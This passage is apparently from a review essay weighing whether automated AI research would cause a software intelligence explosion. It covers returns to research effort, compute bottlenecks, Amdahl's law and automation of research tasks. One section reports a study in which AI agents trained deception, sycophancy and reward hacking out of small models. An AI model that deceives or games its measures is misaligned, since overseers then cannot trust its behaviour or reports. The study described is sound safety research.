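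Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI later in 2025, repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models, the most relevant field, had the highest estimate, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields, roughly 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values well below 1.

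Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that does not depend on counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They give compute two thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one third, because they estimate that AI companies split their research spending roughly that way. With these weights, effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96, compared with almost 2 when counting papers for the same technology.

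### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the estimates from the three fields to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They average the central values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the pace by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on an estimate of recent progress in training efficiency. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months.

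Only a little over three years' worth of software progress happens in those 17 months, most of it towards the end. The calculation is cautious in one respect, since it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when research becomes fully automated. If automation first quadrupled the pace, the same tenfold rise would take a little over four months.

The estimate is less cautious in another respect, because it uses a λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by more than two and a half. If researchers duplicate one another's work, as most people assume, λ should be below 1. Ho and Whitfill call such high values unrealistic. They explain that the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. But the 17-month estimate depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data barely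 constrain. Keeping the same ratio but lowering λ to 1 raises the estimate to about two years, and lowering it to 0.6 raises it to about three. The conclusion that progress would accelerate still holds, but "about 1.5 years" is one possibility among many.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) put the probability that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%.

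### Weaknesses in the estimates

The estimates are based on very little data. For the three fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate of software efficiency, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume steady progress. That assumption may be wrong, since reasoning models may have sped progress up. Computer chess has much better data, because the playing strength of chess programs has been recorded for many years, and its estimate is 0.8. Chess programs are a poor guide to language models, but it is not reassuring that the field with the best data has an estimate below 1.

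Counting research effort is just as hard. A count of papers on language misses some of the work behind language models, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff misses the academic research that OpenAI builds on. These omissions bias the estimate only if the missing work grew at a different rate from the work that was counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies have. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r, perhaps enough to lift the company-based figure of 0.96 above 1.

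A more serious problem is that chips became far more plentiful over the same years, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments and training runs. Some algorithms, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), also bring large gains only with plenty of training compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency in the main training stage has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, these rates imply an r of about 0.8 for the largest models and 0.4 for small ones.

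The bias towards large models may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers who expected more chips every year had little reason to search for algorithms that suit a fixed supply. Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers with a fixed supply might find such algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is a fair reason not to apply the low values directly to a software-driven takeoff, but it doesn't justify the high ones, because nobody knows how productive that search would be.

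It is also unclear whether past human researchers are a good guide to AI ones. The equation treats better software as a larger number of equally able researchers. Ord says this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more productive. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower r. Greater intelligence might be far more useful than greater numbers, which would raise r. But if progress is measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly been much slower than the efficiency figures suggest, which would lower r.

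Some direct evidence suggests that progress levels off sooner for AI agents doing research than for people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have already worked on. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If AI agents behave like this across AI R&D, estimates based on people are too high. However, the agents' results came from a single run, and a stronger model might make much more progress before levelling off.

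The estimates of r for AI also use the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its finished models run, and the two may improve at different rates. Finally, economists have tested Jones's equation on economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but after full automation the research workforce could grow a thousandfold within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, which is absurd because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others.

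These problems push r in both directions, and no one has adjusted for all of them together. Historical data make an r above 1 plausible but don't establish it, and the uncertainty about compute mostly suggests a lower value. Ho and Whitfill conclude that there is little more to learn from statistics on past research and that we would now learn more from controlled experiments.

### Feedback before full automation

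The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper first released in July 2026, derive a condition that also covers the period when people still do part of it. They trace each path by which better software leads to further software improvements, and measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which a result rises when its cause rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each path, then add the results across paths.

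Software progress affects later progress in two ways. The first is direct, as earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. The second is called the core feedback loop, in which more efficient software produces more capable AI, which then improves the software further. If the two effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without any more chips or staff. Better AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. These slower loops may matter a great deal in practice, but they play no part in a software-driven takeoff.

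To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, counting both staff and compute as effort;
- the response of research effort to AI capability;
- the response of AI capability to software efficiency.

The return to research is the same quantity as r. In the growth equation, doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of AI labour, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition is again r > 1. Before full automation, people still do some of the research, so better AI adds less to research effort and the feedback loop is weaker.

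Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

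The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI had raised research effort fourfold by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, the gain would be about 9% per point. On these figures, the feedback loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

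The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. With a twofold uplift, the gain would be about 4% per point and the loop would be three and a half times too weak. In this model, Naam's estimate that the feedback is five to ten times too weak corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold. Much of the disagreement about the loop's strength could therefore depend on how much people trust staff surveys.

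The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho, of a tenfold improvement each year when every stage of development is counted. Ho's estimate would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. A fourfold uplift would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold uplift would not. The return could also be lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort yields less progress than the calculation assumes.

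Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more to research than it used to, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The latest models could therefore be closer to the threshold than the average suggests, or past it. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is how AI capability affects the rate of software progress. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Almost no data on their spending on agents are public.

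## Whether limited computing power stops the acceleration

Most of the last section's estimates of r treat research labour as the only input to research. But researchers also need compute for experiments, because nobody can reliably predict from theory which changes to a network or its training will help. After full automation, a company could have millions of AI researchers proposing experiments but only the chips it already owned. The researchers could choose better experiments by thinking more, but that wouldn't add computing power. They also run on chips themselves, so running more of them may leave less compute for experiments.

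Researchers could get more out of the same compute, for example by designing better experiments and stopping failing ones early. Sceptics reply that these savings run out, while ideas get harder to find and so take more experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the simple growth equation overstates the case for a takeoff if better software does little to reduce the compute that experiments need.

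### The ceiling on research speed

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often assume that it stays constant and combine the inputs as follows:

Y = [sK^ρ + (1−s)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. The share s is the weight of compute. If s is 0.5, 1% more compute currently raises the pace as much as 1% more labour does.

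The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do. If σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used.

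Now suppose ρ is negative, compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero, which leaves only s inside the brackets, so the pace can never exceed s^(1/ρ). The table shows how quickly it approaches this ceiling when s is 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
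| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The ceiling also depends heavily on compute's share, s. Raising s from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

A ceiling, like an r below 1, rules out a self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a short burst. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling each year, β in the growth equation is 0.4, and automation immediately raises the pace of progress to a ceiling of 5.7 times its old level. The pace returns to its old level after about 1.9 years, but the first year brings as much progress as almost three years at the old pace. With a ceiling of 32 times the old level, the first year brings about six years' worth.

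Researchers at Epoch AI have used a ρ of about −0.4 to argue that a software-driven acceleration would soon end. The figure comes from an estimate that σ is 0.7 in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, puts economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100.

### Evidence from four AI companies

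*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. It uses 27 annual observations of staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices for DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

They inferred σ from how the companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep roughly the same amount. If compute per employee rises by 2% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is 2.

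Whitfill and Wu estimated two versions of the model. In the first, research combines labour with compute, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the second, research combines labour with near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs, and the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

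The two versions produce opposite results because they use different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if it can replace staff. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

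If σ is above 1, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration after full automation is still r > 1. If σ is below 1 and compute for experiments is fixed, growth can be explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

There is a good statistical reason to prefer the version with near-frontier experiments. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't change the estimate, but it reversed the result. However, this version relies more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is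 one of the model's two inputs. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and other training outside the final runs, though the two figures may define research differently. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would matter little, but an error that changed over time could bias both estimates.

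The estimate based on raw compute is also sensitive to method. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. At 0.89, the ceiling would be above 300 if s is 0.5, so compute might not limit progress much until late in a takeoff. The estimate based on near-frontier experiments stayed close to or below zero in all their checks.

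Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and think the outcome depends on whether experiments must use proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

### What the correction does to r

Even if σ is exactly 1, so that there is no ceiling, a fixed supply of compute makes a self-sustaining acceleration harder. Doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles research effort, because the compute for experiments stays the same. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if r multiplied by labour's share, 1−s, is still above 1.

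Ho and Whitfill base their two-thirds weight for compute on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, giving compute a 59% share. The share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff but included their equity, and used a broader measure of R&D. Two thirds lies between these figures, and at that weight the correction divides r by three.

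Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and their company-based estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.3. Even the top of their range for language models, 3.2, falls to just above 1. Forethought's earlier reduction, from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2, matches the same correction with labour's share at 50%. For language models, the central r of 1.9 stays above 1 after the correction only if labour's share exceeds 53%. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 would be just above that.

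Using budgets in this way assumes that companies divide their money well, so that an input's share of spending matches its effect on research. An AI company may be unable to hire as many good researchers as it would like, and its wage bill would then understate what labour contributes. The correction also assumes that better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run without making experiments cheaper. If both get cheaper at the same rate, there is no reason to divide r by three.

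### Algorithms that work best at large scale

A shortage of compute can also hold back progress if new algorithms need large training runs to show their full benefit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models, found little sign of this. It attributes a negligible part of past progress to changes in how quickly performance improves with scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined the 2024 analysis's estimate that algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they removed innovations from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations had each saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers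 from LSTMs (an older network design), together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining individually measured gains can greatly overstate their joint effect.

Even when the researchers included published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold. They found most of the missing gain by comparing LSTMs with transformers at different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy performance target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

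Extended to 2023 training budgets, these trends imply a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between network size and the amount of training data. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain.

The 352-fold figure could be far off, because it is extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The experiments also leave out the influence of better data and everything after 2023, including large-scale reinforcement learning. But direct comparisons at several sizes are better evidence of whether gains from algorithms depend on scale than a statistical fit to past models. In past models, better algorithms and bigger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

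If the finding holds for today's algorithms, some apparent software progress is the effect of more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of ever-larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because the improved design always halves the computing power needed. With a fixed stock of chips, the apparent progress relative to LSTMs would stop.

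That would lower r, unless AI researchers found algorithms that suit a fixed supply of computing power. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes a takeoff look more likely.

### Replies to the compute objection

Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas full automation might raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons to put little weight on −0.4,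 but they don't show that the true value is higher.

Manufacturing estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers rather than having smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. In the formula, however, greater intelligence can raise the ceiling only by letting researchers learn more from each experiment, not by counting as more labour.

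History is a stronger argument against treating raw compute and labour as close complements. The compute used to train language models grew roughly ten-million-fold in about a decade, while the number of researchers grew far less. The formula limits the gain from extra compute as well as extra labour, so if ρ were −0.4, labour should have become the bottleneck and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on compute. Instead, that share grew, and their researchers still want more compute.

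This argument is much weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments. As training runs grew, companies needed far more compute to run the same number of experiments at close to full size. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the decade, yet algorithms kept improving. But the number of researchers rose over the same period, which could have made up for the lost experiments if labour and experiments can partly replace each other. The record is therefore evidence against the extreme case in which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, but it is compatible with a moderate ceiling.

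Davidson's most promising reply is that software progress reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. Research effort therefore has no fixed ceiling, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, without the division by three. The benefit is smaller if the computing power needed per experiment falls more slowly than the computing power needed per AI researcher.

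Whitfill and Wu show that this reply fails if a company uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable frontier model and its experiments must match that model. Each experiment then needs as much compute as before, so the number of experiments doesn't rise. A company could avoid this for a while by keeping its largest model equally capable and using the savings for more experiments and more AI researchers. But those researchers wouldn't become smarter until the company trained a better model.

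The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they could predict the results of full-size training from runs a thousandth of the size, they could test a thousand ideas with the compute for one full-size run. Researchers already make such predictions, so the current pace of progress already reflects the benefit. To keep raising the limit that compute places on that pace, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small runs.

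Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting what works in large models. They would have correctly favoured transformers over LSTMs, but greatly understated the advantage. They also misled researchers about how to balance network size against training data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little data in 2020, partly because they had studied small models, and a larger study corrected the advice in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large ones better. A company that tests only small models would discard such algorithms.

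Davidson also argues that AI needs only one route to improvement that uses little compute, such as better software around a finished model. This is possible, but nobody has shown that any such route would improve AI enough to cause a takeoff.

Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 mostly because lower values imply ceilings that seem too low. He finds a maximum pace below ten times today's implausible, given how much unlimited AI labour could improve algorithms, experiments and code. This is a judgement, and a sceptic could accept the lower ceiling. If AI labour alone had caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, that would be evidence against a ceiling as low as twice today's pace, but its researchers may also have had more compute for experiments.

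Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block a takeoff early on but could well do so later. With 1,000 times today's labour, the formula gives a pace of 10 when ρ is −0.2 and 32 when it is 0. Both are very fast. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are about 20 and 316. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That is a demanding test, since it would take more than four years at the recent pace. (Even ample compute might not let all these researchers work productively at once, a separate limit that Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, examines.)

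### Experiments that could settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Random assignment would remove a major weakness of the historical data, in which companies bought more compute and hired more people at the same time. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations have enough compute to do that test at full size, which requires a frontier training run.

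Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomise both the labour and the compute that each team receives. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials.

The managers' answers could help to estimate compute's share, but would be little help in estimating ρ. If s is 0.5, doubling labour alone raises the pace 1.41-fold when ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold when it is −0.4, and no manager could judge progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. Ten times the labour raises the pace 3.2-fold and 2.4-fold respectively, and 1,000 times raises it 32-fold and 4.9-fold. A useful experiment therefore needs to vary labour much more than a company could by hiring people,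 which is a strong reason to use AI agents. Researchers would also have to check the agents' discoveries in larger training runs, since a method that works only in small ones would make compute look less important than it is.

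## Research work that stays human and data that must come from the world

Even with plenty of compute, AI research can't go much faster than the work that people still have to do. If AI does some tasks a hundred times faster while people do the rest at their old speed, the human tasks soon take up nearly all the time. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work k-fold, where s is the fraction of the original working time that those tasks took. The whole then speeds up by this factor:

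1/((1−s) + s/k)

The term 1−s is the time people still need, and s/k is the time AI needs. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the human part takes 10% of the original time and the AI part takes 0.9%. The work goes about 9 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times faster. This rule is called Amdahl's law. Amdahl presented it in 1967 for computer programs in which some steps have to run one after another, according to the blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*.

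| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

The last column equals 1/(1−s), so the limit doubles whenever the human share halves, and it disappears only at full automation. But the limit can stop mattering much earlier. If AI is ten times faster than people and already does 99% of the work, automating the last 1% makes the research as a whole only 9% faster, though this gain grows as AI gets faster.

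The rule can be too pessimistic, because AI also helps with tasks that people still do. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI had made no difference to the other 74%, research could have sped up at most 1.35-fold, far less than the staff reported. Researchers can also replace some scarce human work with plentiful AI work, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as separate from the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

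### How fast the human share has to shrink

A self-sustaining acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that it can happen even if people always keep some of the work, provided that their share keeps shrinking fast enough. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling on research effort in this model is

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

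times what the human staff could do alone. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If σ is zero, the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated is about 370 instead of 10.

AI also has to use less compute per task. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Reducing compute per task isn't enough on its own either, because the tasks that still need humans limit progress. Whether progress accelerates depends on which improves more slowly, the range of tasks AI can do or the compute it needs for each one.

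Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year while AI progressed at its recent pace. For progress to accelerate without more staff, the ceiling has to rise faster than that, so the human share has to shrink by at least 28% a year if σ is 0.61, or at least 58% if σ is zero.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of the work is shrinking from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's 96 test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On these figures, software progress alone shrinks the human share by about 69% a year, which is enough even when σ is zero.

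In simulations that varied all the inputs, the human share shrank fast enough in 85% of cases. The cost of running AI also fell fast enough in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a takeoff. On these estimates, the cost of running AI is a more likely obstacle than human tasks.

But the model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. METR's tasks are also mostly well specified, so they are weak evidence about work without a clear measure of success. If AI still can't automate some short tasks, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon keeps growing.

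### Which tasks remain

No public list shows which research tasks AI can already do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic staff sorted the company's model R&D into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but they published only totals. Tests of particular skills are more informative, and their results depend heavily on whether there is a good way to score the work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), out of small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, saw the resulting score and tried again.

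The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that a method closed, across three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal. For all ten failures, they also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

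To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety research and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

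However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each kind of behaviour. The ability to test many methods may therefore explain much of the agents' advantage. People also chose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that in future people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

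Some research has no good score to judge it by. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident rater saw a clear difference in quality.

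The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. The other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck.

The result doesn't fit well with Tadepalli's assumption about task length. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while AI can often complete well-specified tasks that take people hours. But part of the problem may be easy to fix. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, although their instructions warned against this. On 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy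 by 17 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well researchers' preferences identify good research. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among confident ratings after discussion, and higher still for pairs with a large gap in scores. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. This is a more relevant test because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

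AI companies may therefore be able to automate much of the search for better algorithms before AI has good research judgement, since many ideas for improving AI take little compute to test. Judgement matters more when each test takes a lot of compute. An agent can try 200 methods at 30 minutes each, but no company can try 200 full-size training runs, so poor judgement about which ones to try would waste compute that is already scarce.

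### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that losses of this kind will prevent a fast takeoff even as AI contributes more and more to its own development. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. In his account, recursive self-improvement rests on three premises: models can keep improving themselves in a closed loop, each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes on.

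Lambert doubts that the loop can close because the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of training after the main run is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

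The experiment by Chen and colleagues, published five months later, partly addresses this. Their agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. In an early trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's scores on the same ten kinds of bad behaviour. But a frontier model has to do far more than avoid these, so Lambert's point about combining many improvements still stands. That is a reason to doubt that full automation will come soon, but a self-sustaining acceleration may not require full automation.

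Lambert's case against ever-bigger improvements relies on a "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen: the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence includes the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is the problem of ideas getting harder to find, which estimates of the returns to research effort already include to the extent that it has shown up in the data. Better AI software also creates more AI researchers, whereas patents did not create more inventors. The difficulty could still grow faster than it has so far, especially as AI systems get more complex, but the existence of a brake doesn't show that it will.

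Lambert also doubts that models that get better at many tasks will necessarily get better at building their successors. He notes that their writing has roughly stopped improving at a certain level of human taste, and he expects something similar in research because there are too many directions to search and no single target. The results of *TASTE* support him for now. But researchers can test a new algorithm more directly than they can test a paragraph, so AI can learn from its failures even if it starts with poor taste.

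Lambert's claim that repetition and waste will increase as companies add agents is easier to accept. The λ in the growth equation already allows for duplicated effort, but a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would be more serious. Epoch AI points out that the outcome would then also depend on how quickly better technology raises that limit. According to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of Lambert's essay, internal politics will also continue to shape who gets compute, which slows the loop for as long as people make those decisions.

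However, a fast takeoff can occur even if the process has losses. It requires either that enough of each gain remains to produce a larger one, or that the initial jump is so large that progress stays very fast while its effect fades. Lambert gives good reasons to expect friction but does not estimate how much. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which is some evidence against a linear trend, although Lambert did expect a year or more of rapid progress.

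### Automating software and chip research together

The loop could also be stronger if it extends beyond software. Better AI can help design better chips, which run more AI researchers, and it can raise economic output, which pays for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as a network in which progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive. In this model, growth is explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

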